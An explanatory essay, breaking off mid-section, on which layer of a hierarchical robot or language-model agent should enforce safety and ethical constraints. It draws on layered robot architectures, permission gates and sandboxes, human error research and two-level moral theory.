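# Which layer of a hierarchical agent should hold its safety and ethical constraints

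## What are the layers of an agent, and what kinds of constraint could each hold?

A hierarchical agent is a robot or computer program whose control system has layers that run at different speeds. In the most common design, a fast layer turns sensor readings into movement, a middle layer carries out stored routines, and a slow layer plans ahead. Engineers have used this design in office robots and spacecraft, and many software agents that run on language models have a similar structure. All of these agents operate under limits, such as that a robot must not run into people or that an office agent must not email a client's files to a stranger. The layer in which designers place a limit affects which facts the limit can depend on, how soon it takes effect and how it is likely to fail. Psychologists sort human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes partly by the level of control where they begin,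 which gives some reason to expect the same limit to fail differently in different layers.

### Why robots ended up with three layers

Until about 1985, most researchers built a robot's control system in three parts. The first built a model of the world from sensor data, the second used the model to plan how to reach a goal, and the third carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this "sense-plan-act" design. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready. And when one step went wrong, the robot carried on to the next even though the plan no longer fitted the situation. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome" because somebody has to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

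*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system into layers by behaviour. The lowest layer only avoids contact with objects. The second wanders about without hitting things, the third explores, and planning comes near the top. Engineers debug the lowest layer thoroughly and then never alter it. Each new layer runs alongside the old ones and can replace their signals with its own. Robots built this way were quick and stored hardly any information about the world that could go out of date.

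These robots had to rely on their sensors, though. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and never return, and a robot with no memory of the wall it detected a second ago may drive into it. The designs also became hard to extend, because upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones. The most ambitious of these robots, Herbert, searched an office for soda cans, but according to Gat there is no record of it completing a retrieval without a fault.

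Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently kept both the fast reactive part and the slow planner and added a sequencing part to connect them. In *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995) reported a "surprising consensus" on three layers. They noted that the psychologist Allen Newell had divided human action in much the same way, into bands of 1 to 10 milliseconds, a tenth of a second to ten seconds, and minutes to hours. They admitted that nobody yet knew exactly how the middle layer should keep the fast and slow parts in step.

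### Memory and time in each layer

Gat explains why there are three layers by what each one stores, because stored information can stop matching the world. The controller, at the bottom, stores almost nothing. The sequencer, in the middle, stores a record of what has happened, and the deliberator, on top, stores predictions.

Each layer also has a time limit. The controller links sensors directly to motors, and every pass through its code must finish within a short, fixed time. Anything it stores should also expire after a fixed time, so that it does not act on outdated information for long. Gat adds that controller code should detect its own failures, since the layers above can repair only the failures reported to them. The sequencer chooses which of the controller's behaviours to run and supplies their settings. It must keep up with changes in the surroundings, so it usually cannot search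 through alternatives or predict the future. The deliberator does slower work, such as planning a route, during which the robot may switch behaviours several times.

Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, give rough cycle times for a design closely related to Gat's. Their lowest layer cycles in milliseconds, their sequencer in tenths of a second, and their planner in seconds to tens of seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel a few millimetres during one cycle of the lowest layer and tens of centimetres during one cycle of the sequencer, and it could cross a room while the planner works.

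Gat's robot Alfred shows how the layers divide the work. Its controller constantly ran a safety routine that stopped the robot when its sonars detected an object close to the front, and slowed it when the object was further out. A single reading could slow Alfred, but it sped up again only after a run of clear readings, so one missed echo did little harm. When an obstacle was directly ahead, the readings gave no reason to prefer left or right, so the controller did not turn and the sequencer chose the direction. The sequencer also recorded which exits the robot had already tried. The deliberator compared Alfred's turns with a map of the maze and planned its paths.

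The borders between the layers were not strict. The response to a collision belonged in the sequencer by Gat's criteria, but he moved it down into the controller because Alfred detected collisions from its motor current, and by then the drive mechanism was already under strain. Gat says the three layers come from experience with robots and have no deeper theory behind them. "Fast" means fast relative to the surroundings, so in a slow enough world the controller could contain a planner.

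### The same layers in other agents

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward to use learned routines, called options, as well as single actions. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out, while ordinary code, called orchestration code, passes messages between them and keeps track of the steps. The parts of both kinds of agent correspond roughly to Gat's layers.

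| Layer | Stored information | In a robot | In hierarchical reinforcement learning | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Almost none | Steering, braking, obstacle avoidance | Basic actions | Tool code and permission checks |
| Sequencer | What has happened so far | Stored routines, such as docking | Learned routines (options) | Orchestration code |
| Deliberator | Predictions | Route and task planner | The policy that picks routines | The model, reading its instructions and reasoning |

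The bottom-right cell is the weakest, because a language model both reacts and plans. The same network may refuse a request in its first few words, much like a trained reflex, or write pages of reasoning before it acts. The learning column has a similar weakness. The policy that picks routines is at the top of the hierarchy, but it can be a learned response to the current situation that doesn't look ahead, in which case it isn't a deliberator in Gat's sense.

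Language models also differ from the planners that Gat had in mind. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) observe that a classical planner builds its plans from a fixed vocabulary, so every step names something the robot can at least attempt. A language model can write "Carefully organize the workspace", which matches no skill the robot has. Their system therefore lets the model propose steps but gives a fixed program sole authority to move the robots. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) describes a software agent with a similar separation. Only one of its four layers calls a language model, and ordinary code and tools do all the reasoning about hard constraints.

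Some limits on an agent lie outside it, such as a locked medicine cupboard for a robot. For language-model agents, *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) lists four places to put a constraint: the prompt, the orchestration code, the tools, and a policy layer outside the agent's own process, which includes things like network rules and access rights. Gat's scheme has no place for the policy layer. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program surrounding the model enforces permission rules, while written instructions only change what the model tries to do. A University of Vermont guide to Claude Code contrasts these rules, which still run inside the agent's program, with a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces.

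### Constraints, hard and otherwise

A constraint is a limit on behaviour that holds regardless of what the agent would gain by crossing it. Besanson's framework sorts constraints into three classes. The agent may never cross a hard constraint. It may cross a soft constraint if it accepts a stated penalty. For example, a robot might dip into its battery reserve but then have to spend ten minutes off duty recharging. Under an escalation constraint, the agent hands the decision to a person. Claude Code's permission rules include hard constraints, called "deny" rules, which block an action, and escalation constraints, called "ask" rules, which require the agent to stop and consult the user.

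Constraints are different from goals. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids them to assist in a bioweapons attack but does not direct them to prevent such attacks. It treats hard constraints as filters on the available actions and says the model should not weigh these constraints against other aims. According to the constitution, the model can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing to act, because they only forbid actions.

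That property does not carry over as easily to robots. Alfred could not just stop after a collision, because the motors would have held the strain in place. Some rules also require action. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives a home-care robot two minutes to call emergency support after a smoke alarm, and doing nothing breaks that rule.

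Constraints also differ in how much interpretation they need. Once an engineer has chosen the distance for Alfred's stopping zone, a sonar reading settles whether an object is inside it. Many safety limits can be checked this way, but many ethical constraints require more judgment. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) discusses a nursing-home robot that opens the curtains on request unless the resident is undressed, and opens them even then if the resident is highly distressed. To define "undressed", the resident gives each garment a score and sets a threshold, which is 0.8 in the paper's example. One sock and a hat score 0.12 and 0.11, and their total of 0.23 is below the threshold, so the robot treats the resident as undressed. A program can do that sum in the fastest layer of any robot, but only because the resident did the interpretation beforehand by choosing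 the scores, and the robot cannot tell if those scores are wrong for the situation.

### A care robot with three constraints

Imagine a care home with a robot that carries meals and medicine to residents' rooms. Its managers want it to obey three constraints:

- Limit speed near people.
- Do not enter a resident's room during rest hours, except in an emergency.
- Do not deceive the resident about medication.

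The speed limit is hard and measurable. The managers must pick a speed and a distance. After that, the sensors are enough, as long as they detect the person.

A clock can settle when the rest-hours rule applies, but no single instrument detects an emergency. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the standard form for rules with such exceptions as a condition and a response, followed by "unless" clauses that each have their own alternative response. For example, the robot that Calinescu and colleagues describe calls emergency support within four minutes of detecting a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. The designers had to choose something observable, spoken assent, to stand in for respect for the person's autonomy. For doubtful cases, the care home could also use an escalation constraint that has the robot call the night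 nurse.

Medication is the hardest of the three. A false statement about a pill is a clear breach, but it is less clear whether the robot commits one by silently delivering a dessert into which a nurse has crushed the tablet. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* reports that staff do give medicine covertly, that no clear international guidance exists, and that homes typically write their own policies. Public opinion would not settle the question either. In *Ethics 4.0*, people judged human and robotic healthcare agents faced with a patient who refuses medication. They rated respecting the refusal as warmer and more morally acceptable, but rated the agent that put the patient's health first as more competent and more trustworthy. The study did not test lying, but it is relevant because a patient's refusal is exactly what would give a robot a reason to lie.

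### Four tests for a placement

Bonasso and colleagues had to decide which layer should hold each part of an ordinary task. They went by speed, by the amount of data involved, by the functions each layer already had, and by how easily people needed to change the result. A constraint adds a demand that ordinary tasks do not make, which is that no action may go round it. Any proposed placement therefore has to answer four questions:

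1. Does the layer have the information that the constraint depends on?
2. Does it have the time to act on it?
3. Does every action pass through it?
4. Can people inspect it and correct it?

Layers at both ends of the hierarchy lack information. In an example from the symposium collection *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995), a short reading on a forward sensor may mean an obstacle to avoid or the ticket counter that the robot is meant to approach, and the reading alone is not enough to distinguish them. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control* describes a delivery robot whose top layer works with named locations while the lower layers have only coordinates. The lower layers of such a robot could not apply a rule about a particular resident's room unless someone first translated it into coordinates. But in Bonasso and colleagues' robots, images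 and sonar readings stay in the bottom layer and only brief signals travel up, so a planner at the top may have no sign yet of a person stepping out of a doorway.

Response time matters most for the speed limit. Besanson puts a call to a strong language model at tens of seconds and a simple check in code at microseconds to a few milliseconds. A robot can't wait for the model before it brakes, but it can wait a little before it answers a question about a pill.

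Coverage means that every action must pass through the check. In computer security, a component called a reference monitor does this for every protected action, and it must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. A gate in an agent applies the same idea, as a check outside the planner that every proposed action must pass. A layer at the bottom of the hierarchy is not necessarily a gate, since in Brooks's design a higher layer can suppress the signals of the layer that avoids collisions. A check outside the agent can also miss some actions. The University of Vermont's guide notes that the sandbox restrains shell commands and every program they start, but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which needs its own permission rule.

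Liu and colleagues tested a gate, a fixed program that authorises each step of a plan. Even with better information about the robots' skills and rules, their planner sent out invalid commands more than 20% of the time. With the gate, the rate fell to zero, and the gate blocked every fault the researchers injected. It checked whether a robot had the required skill, or whether loading came before departure, and did not have to recognise lies.

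Constraints tend to be easiest to inspect in the middle of the hierarchy. In Bonasso and colleagues' robots, the lowest layer runs compiled code with fixed connections, while an operator can edit the sequencer's routines and the planner's operators during a run. A language model complicates this because anyone can edit its instructions in a minute but can't easily check the effect. Anthropic acknowledges that specific rules make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, but warns that they can be applied poorly in unforeseen situations. The care home's managers could read a rest-hours rule and correct it the same evening. For the medication constraint, the language model is the part of the robot best able to tell whether a sentence would mislead a resident, but the managers would find its judgement the hardest to check.

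## How do people fail at each level of control?

A nurse on a medication round does much of the work, such as opening packets and signing charts, without thinking about it. If a resident is asleep, the nurse follows a rule for late doses. If a resident reacts to a drug in a way nobody on the ward has seen before, there may be no rule, and the nurse has to work out what to do. People make errors in all three situations, but the causes differ, and people notice some kinds of error much more readily than others.

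### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer, drew up the scheme behind much of this research. In 1974 Rasmussen and a colleague, Jensen, studied how people solve real technical problems. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, a review of research on human error, note that these people often worked quite differently from the rational problem-solvers whom psychologists liked to study. Rasmussen (1983) went on to describe three "typical levels of performance":

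- At the skill-based level, a person carries out a practised routine more or less automatically.
- At the rule-based level, the person recognises a familiar kind of problem and applies a stored solution, of the form "if this is the situation, do that".
- At the knowledge-based level, no stored solution fits, and the person has to reason one out on the spot.

The levels resemble Gat's controller, sequencer and deliberator, but they describe a single person who moves among them, often within one task.

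The psychologist James Reason matched kinds of error to these levels. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, when someone has the right intention but fails to carry it out correctly. Mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels, when someone follows a wrong plan as intended. Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, gives four examples from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose because they don't know that kidney disease requires it has made a knowledge-based mistake.

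In both kidney examples the patient gets the wrong dose of the same drug. The chart alone would not show which kind of mistake the doctor made, because that depends on what the doctor knew and intended.

An error's type does not determine how much harm it does. Reason points out that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster causes brief embarrassment, while the same sort of slip by an operator in a nuclear power station can help to cause a disaster.

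### Three families of slips

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by the stage of action at which they began. Norman assumes that people store a practised routine as a set of schemas, which are organised pieces of memory that can direct action. The intention is the top-level schema, and forming it activates lower-level schemas for the parts of the task. Each of these starts only when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough, and a very active schema can start on a rather poor match.

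Norman's example is the drive home from the university. He only has to intend to go home, and the schemas for steering, braking and turning run automatically while he talks to a passenger. If he wants to stop at the fish shop, he has to add a schema that triggers at the right junction. If that schema isn't active enough when he gets there, he follows his usual route home without stopping at the shop.

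Some slips begin while the person is forming the intention. In what Norman calls a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. For example, someone answered his office telephone by bellowing "Come in". Other slips occur because the intention is too loosely specified. A person who meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket threw it into the toilet, which is also an open container but was in another room.

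A second family of slips comes from faulty activation. A strong habit can capture a weaker routine that resembles it. One person who had been playing a lot of cards counted pages at a copying machine as "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King." The surroundings can also activate the wrong routine. Reason began studying error in the early 1970s after a slip of roughly this type, when his cat howled for food while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. A schema can also fade too soon, leaving people in front of an open refrigerator wondering what they came for.

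In the remaining group of errors, the right schemas are active but start at the wrong moment or not at all. A runner who was counting his steps planned to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead, but she said it first and he replied "Thirty-three". Another person thought of asking a companion to make more coffee but never said it aloud, and later complained that there wasn't any.

Norman uses "slip" more broadly than Reason does, including forgotten intentions, which Reason calls lapses. His mode errors also resemble Reason's rule-based mistakes, since the person carries out a sensible routine in the wrong circumstances. Mode errors can do a lot of damage. In one experimental text editor, a user tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was expecting commands, which destroyed the whole manuscript and the ability to undo the change.

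### Moving between the levels

In 1990 Reason combined Rasmussen's levels with the research on slips to form his generic error-modelling system, which describes how a person changes level during a task. Someone working at the skill-based level checks now and then that things are going to plan. If they find a problem, they look for a stored rule that fits it. According to *Human Error Types* (2024), an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, people turn to reasoning only once they recognise that none of their rules fits.

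*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's later books, explains that people use the two upper levels only when they realise there is a problem. Anyone who misses the check, or makes it at the wrong moment, carries on with the routine. A person who finds a rule that seems to fit may never start to reason, even when the situation requires it.

In *Human Error*, Reason (1990) calls the resulting errors "strong but wrong". The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* explains the phrase as behaviour that fits past practice rather than present circumstances. Norman's drive past the fish shop is an example at the skill-based level. Train drivers have passed red signals because they had always met a green one at that spot and saw what they expected.

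*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), a thesis on incidents that airline pilots reported, includes an example of a rule-based error. A captain who was new to the aircraft wanted to avoid raising the nose too early, so he waited for the automatic voice to call out 30 feet and then 20 feet. That is normally a good rule, but he didn't know that the system skips these calls if the aircraft is descending too quickly. The aircraft was descending too quickly, so the calls didn't come and he landed very hard.

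Reason's list of ways to misapply a good rule includes "first exceptions", the first times a previously reliable rule fails. A night nurse who has kept residents' doors shut during rest hours for two years without an emergency has a very strong rule but has never met an exception to it.

The form of these errors is fairly predictable to an observer who knows the person's habits. Knowledge-based mistakes vary much more. Their causes, according to Reason, include confirmation bias, overconfidence, neglect of whatever is out of sight, and trouble with processes that grow exponentially. In another of Alexander's cases, a captain broke off an unsteady approach below 100 feet with certain instruments switched off. The automatic control of engine power disconnects in that condition, so the engines stayed at full thrust as he levelled off, and the aircraft flew too fast. He made the mistake because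 he had never learned about the disconnection, not because a rule or habit misled him.

### Violations

Slips, lapses and mistakes are unintended failures, whereas a violation is a deliberate departure from a rule that the person knows. According to Darby, Reason came to see the importance of violations after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986. At the start of a test, a slip left the reactor running at too low a power. The operators couldn't bring the power back up to the planned level but continued the test, in serious breach of the safety procedures. This violation also involved a mistake, because the operators didn't fully understand the physics of the reactor.

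Reason distinguishes several motives for breaking rules. Some people cut corners routinely to save time or effort, and a few enjoy the thrill. Others can't see how to do the job without breaking a rule, often after managers have tightened procedures in response to the latest accident. The benefits are immediate, while the possible consequences, such as injury or dismissal, seem remote and usually don't happen. So Reason doubts that harsher punishment helps much, and recommends workable procedures that describe the quickest way to do the job properly.

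Violations are common enough to matter. In an Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) survey, aircraft maintenance workers reported memory lapses and procedure shortcuts more often than any other human failures. But violations don't fit into statistics about how often people detect their own errors. Alexander left them out of her study because a person who breaks a rule on purpose already knows it. Other people will only find out if they look, and the violator may have reasons to hide it.

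### How many errors people make, and how many they fix

SKYbrary gives a set of percentages that safety trainers often repeat. They originate in Reason's 1990 book, which has a chapter on *The detection of errors*. According to Alexander, Reason got his detection figures by averaging results from studies by Allwood, by Bagnara and colleagues, and by Rizzo and colleagues, all published between 1984 and 1987. The last column below can be calculated from the others.

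| Level | Share of all errors | Noticed by the person | Noticed and corrected | Left uncorrected, out of 100 errors at all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 61% | 86% | 70% | 18 |
| Rule-based | 27% | 73% | 50% | 14 |
| Knowledge-based | 11% | 70% | 25% | 8 |

About 40 in every 100 errors stay uncorrected. Knowledge-based mistakes make up 11% of all errors but about 21% of those left uncorrected. Skill-based errors are still the largest uncorrected group, at a little under half.

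The levels differ more in how often people correct the errors they notice than in how often they notice them. If the two columns describe the same errors, people fix about four out of five of the skill-based errors they notice, but only a little over one in three of the knowledge-based ones. This makes sense because someone who has typed the wrong digit knows the right one, whereas someone who discovers that a plan has failed may not have a better one.

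The figures are less precise than they look. SKYbrary reports that people noticed 75 to 95% of errors at the skill-based level, 50 to 90% at the rule-based level and 50 to 80% at the knowledge-based level. These ranges overlap a lot. The experiments were also small, and their tasks were very different from work in a cockpit or a hospital ward. Allwood had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistical problems. Rizzo and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while they looked things up in a database, and the participants noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors.

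The two conditions in the database experiment gave different results for the knowledge-based level. In one, the researchers varied the complexity of the task over four sessions, and people missed 16% of their slips and lapses, 14% of their rule-based mistakes and 18% of their knowledge-based mistakes, which are similar rates. In the other, the item to find changed each time but the record that held it did not, and people missed 5%, 6% and 32%, respectively.

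Alexander objects instead that the 86% lumps slips together with lapses. Allwood's results suggest that this hides a difference between them. His participants caught 87% of their execution errors, which were mostly slips, and 52% of their errors in choosing a method. Those two groups account for nearly all of the 69% of errors they caught overall, so they can have caught only about a quarter of the remaining errors, more than half of which were skipped steps.

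Raw counts are also a poor guide to which kind of work is most error-prone, because people spend much more time on routine work. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* (2002) corrected for this by comparing 99 errors that 72 aircraft mechanics had reported with the opportunities for each type of error. Hobbs (2004) describes how researchers gathered such data. Every 15 minutes, they asked 25 engineers at two international airlines whether their current task was routine, a familiar problem or an unfamiliar one, which gave 666 observations. After the study adjusted for opportunity, the order reversed, with skill-based work the most reliable and knowledge-based work the least.

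The raw shares also vary between fields. The ATSB found that skill-based errors were the most common type in aviation accidents in both Australia and the United States. But in *Human Failure*, an analysis of 2,000 medical incident reports, slips and lapses directly caused only one incident in ten, and knowledge-based errors contributed directly to about a quarter. Reason's shares of 61, 27 and 11 percent are therefore a poor guide to the shares in other jobs. The ranking by opportunity is more useful, although it is based mainly on one trade.

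### Why people catch slips and miss the rest

Norman says that to detect an error, a person needs some mechanism that compares what happened with what they expected, and the two must differ. They differ in a slip because the action conflicts with the intention, which the person has in mind or can soon recall. Someone who means to make coffee but reaches for the tea therefore has a good chance of noticing quickly.

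A mistake produces no such conflict. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) review the research in *Prospective issues for error detection* and conclude that people can detect mistakes only from the outcome, because the action matches the plan. Even the outcome can mislead at first. SKYbrary observes that a person who makes a rule-based mistake initially gets what they asked for. A doctor who has used the wrong formula sees the dose that the formula gives, and the trouble appears later, if at all, in the patient. It can also be unclear what the right plan would have been, so people may keep arguing about whether there was a mistake even after someone has pointed it out.

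Another reason lapses are hard to notice is that nothing happens, so there is nothing to compare. Norman writes that if a person has forgotten both the action and the intention, there is little to alert either that person or an onlooker. Reason adds that people can lose a step while making the plan, holding it in memory, carrying it out, or checking their progress, and he considers omissions the most frequent type of error.

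Blavier and colleagues cite experiments by Doireau and colleagues in which observers caught other people's mistakes more easily than their slips, the reverse of the usual pattern. This fits the explanation fairly well, although Blavier and colleagues present it as a contrary result. An observer often can't tell that someone meant to press a different button, but may see at once that the plan is bad, especially if the observer is an expert with no attachment to it. Similarly, studies of control rooms found that operators tended to stay fixed on their first diagnosis of a fault until somebody with a fresh view came in.

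Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, used diaries to sort nearly 600 errors by how people discovered them. Sometimes a person noticed something about the action itself, as typists do when a keystroke feels wrong. Other times they noticed the error from its result, or because something stopped them from continuing, as happens when somebody tries the wrong key in a lock. By Alexander's account, the diaries came from 75 people. They found 39.5% of the errors through the outcome, 11.2% through the action and 7.6% because something stopped them, and another person pointed out 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately because people typically discovered them when something reminded them.

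These people caught most of their own errors, but a diary can hold only the errors its writer eventually learned about. Alexander describes an older hospital study that shows how many may be missing. In 1962 Barker had an observer watch nine nurses give out medicines. The observer recorded 93 errors, of which 37% were doses the nurse never gave. The nurses noticed none of them, and one nurse made eight. Barker estimated that the hospital's staff made about 51,000 such errors in a year in which they filed 36 reports.

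### Who caught the pilots' errors

Alexander examined whether the laboratory findings hold up in a job where errors can kill people. She used the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential incident reports from pilots and others in US aviation. She reviewed 1,091 reports about commercial passenger flights and kept 245, excluding those that involved no crew error, described a deliberate violation, came from someone outside the crew, or didn't explain how anyone had detected the error. Two researchers coded each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

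They counted 49 slips, 101 lapses and 94 mistakes. Alexander had expected few slips, since pilots usually correct them before there is anything to report. Inattention contributed to 89% of the lapses and 80% of the slips, but only 39% of the mistakes. Interruptions, for instance by a flight attendant, led to 20 lapses and no slips. Reducing interruptions in the cockpit would therefore prevent some lapses but do little about slips.

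Where the reports showed who caught the error, air traffic controllers caught 53%, the pilot who made it 24%, the other crew member 19% and other ground staff the rest. Controllers are the last of several layers of defence, a model of safety that Reason made famous. But their share is probably too high, because pilots who file a report can escape a penalty for an unintended breach of the rules, and so have most reason to file when a controller has already seen the breach.

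Pilots caught 14% of their own slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes. These differences were not statistically significant and did not fit Reason's account. Detection did differ by level of control. Pilots caught 19% of their skill-based errors and only 3 of 29 rule-based ones, but 12 of 24 knowledge-based ones. This surprised Alexander, because earlier research had suggested that people find knowledge-based errors the hardest to notice. Her explanation is that pilots who apply a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't look for contrary evidence, while pilots who are improvising feel uncertain and watch the result.

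That is plausible, and it would make a well-learned but wrong rule the most dangerous case for self-detection. But the evidence is thin, since 12 cases out of 24 is a small number and the reports leave out every mistake that nobody noticed, likely including many at the knowledge-based level. In both Reason's pooled figures and Alexander's, people are worse at noticing rule-based errors than skill-based ones. The two sets of figures conflict on whether reasoning makes errors harder or easier to notice.

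Routine checks revealed 47% of the lapses that a crew member caught and for which the researchers could identify the cue. Alexander notes that pilots often made the check late, after the aircraft had strayed from its assigned height or course. A scheduled check can therefore make up for the missing feedback, but only when the check is due.

### The hindsight objection

Some safety researchers think the whole scheme rests on a confusion. Read and colleagues trace the dispute to the early 1980s, when Erik Hollnagel questioned whether "human error" exists as a distinct phenomenon. People constantly adjust how they work, usually with good results, and an investigator calls an adjustment an error after it has ended badly. Sidney Dekker later argued for a "new view", in which a so-called error is a sign of trouble in the wider system and is where an investigation should begin. Otherwise, according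 to *Perspectives on Human Error*, people tend to blame whoever stood closest to the failure and then call for retraining, more procedures and more automation.

The objection is especially strong for slips, lapses and mistakes, because these categories depend on what a person intended, which a coder usually has to infer afterwards. In Reason's scheme, for example, every mistake is either rule-based or knowledge-based, but Alexander's coders found 94 mistakes and only 59 errors at those two levels. At least 35 errors must therefore have been coded as mistakes in one classification and as skill-based in the other, which is impossible under Reason's definitions.

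Not all of the evidence comes from looking back at accidents. Allwood's and Rizzo's participants spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, which recorded each intention before the outcome was known, and Norman included a slip in his collection only if someone had written it down immediately. Hobbs and Williamson, in *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, also collected 619 safety occurrences and found that each type of error had its own set of contributing factors. Arbitrary labels would not produce that pattern. This finding isn't decisive, because the same questionnaires supplied both the errors and the factors, and people who think they forgot something may look for a distraction to explain it.

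The critics have a stronger case about causes. Reason himself reports that British researchers studied trains that had passed signals at danger and found that a small number of signals accounted for a large proportion of the cases. That points to badly placed signals more than to careless drivers. Read and colleagues conclude that research on individual error has been useful and that the field must now move on to the failures of whole systems.

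One of the earliest cases in their review suggests that investigators need both. In 1942 the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated why B-17 bomber pilots had so many crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat next to each other, and pilots busy with the landing were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the landing gear control and a wedge to the flap control, and these errors almost disappeared. An investigator who stopped at "pilot error" would never have looked at the switches, and one who took the slip for a mistake might have retrained the pilots on what the flaps do.

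## Do people hold their moral constraints in habit, in rules or in reasoning?

A nurse who never lies to residents about their medicine might refrain because she feels uneasy as soon as she starts a false sentence, because she remembers a rule against lying, or because she works out each time what the lie would lead to. Philosophers have argued about which of these people should rely on, and psychologists have run experiments to find out which they actually use.

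### Hare's two levels

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people need two kinds of moral thinking. He introduced the idea in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and, according to the profile *Richard M. Hare*, developed it fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow general principles, such as not stealing, which they have learned so thoroughly that breaking one feels wrong. At the critical level, they set those feelings aside. According to a review of *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, Hare wanted critical thinking to rest only on the logic of moral concepts, which he believed led to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone affected.

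Hare did not want people to think critically all the time. He imagined an "archangel", who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, and a "prole", who can only follow intuitions. An archangel could work out the best act on every occasion. Real people are short of time and facts, and they tend to conclude that whatever suits them is for the best. A nurse with twenty residents waiting could easily believe that a small lie about a tablet does no harm. She will probably do more good over a career if she rules out lying than if she weighs each lie. For similar reasons, *Rules of war and moral reasoning* (Hare, 1972) recommends teaching and reinforcing general principles until they become part of a person's character.

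People still need critical thinking to choose their principles. According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare also called for it when two principles conflict, and when something about a case is so unusual that the principles may not suit it.

Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, objected that a person cannot hold a principle firmly while regarding it as a mere device. At work, the nurse believes that lying to a resident wrongs the resident, but when she reflects, she believes that her dislike of lying is a useful trait that tends to produce good results. If she takes the second belief seriously, she may stop seeing any wrong in a lie that would clearly produce good results. Williams (2009) raises the same difficulty for the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. People do not hold their deepest commitments as means to something else, so a theory that treats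 those commitments as means may have to be hidden from the people who live by it.

One reply is that the nurse can do the two kinds of thinking at different times, reflecting on her day off and simply being honest at work. But Hare allows critical thinking in unusual cases, and somebody who wants to break a principle has a motive to find her own case unusual. How serious this problem is depends on how people hold their principles. If reflection can easily switch off the nurse's aversion to lying, Williams is right to worry. If her beliefs about the aversion hardly affect it, Hare's scheme is safer, though she may have trouble overriding the aversion when she should.

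### Feelings about acts and forecasts of outcomes

In *Action, outcome, and value*, Cushman (2013) argues for dividing moral thought into two systems drawn from research on how animals and machines learn from reward, rather than into the emotional and rational parts that psychologists often use. One system values each kind of action by how it has turned out before. The other predicts an action's outcomes from a mental model of cause and effect, and values the action by those outcomes.

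The habit-like system needs only a simple sum. After each experience it adjusts the stored value of the action:

new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose a child pushes other children, each push ends in tears, which count as a reward of −10, and the learning rate is 0.2. Over three pushes, the stored value of pushing falls from 0 to −2, then −3.6, then about −4.9. The child then feels reluctant to push anyone, even a friend who has asked for a push on a sledge, because the stored value doesn't record why pushing was bad.

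The predicting system multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It can use a new fact immediately, such as that the friend is on a sledge, but it has to work through the consequences, which is slow when there are many.

Cushman uses the distinction to explain a well-known puzzle. A runaway train is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one person. In another, you are on a footbridge and can stop the train only by pushing a large man in front of it. Both actions kill one person to save five, but people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man. Cushman's explanation is that most people have a long history of learning that pushing people is bad, and no such history with levers.

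A stored aversion might also explain why some moral limits feel absolute. In *From moral concern to moral constraint*, Cushman finds it unsettling that the brain seems to make moral decisions with much the same mechanisms as ordinary ones, since people often feel that morality places an absolute limit on them. An aversion to the act itself would feel like a limit because it doesn't shrink as the benefits of the act grow. But the aversion is finite, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and in that respect it is closer to a soft constraint than a hard one.

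### Pretend murders

If people are averse to certain kinds of action, they should feel that aversion even when they know the action is harmless. Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Simulating Murder* with 108 volunteers in three groups. The first group carried out five pretend attacks. They hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a metal replica handgun in the assistant's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The second group watched someone else carry out the pretend attacks. The third performed actions that took similar effort but didn't resemble attacks, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife.

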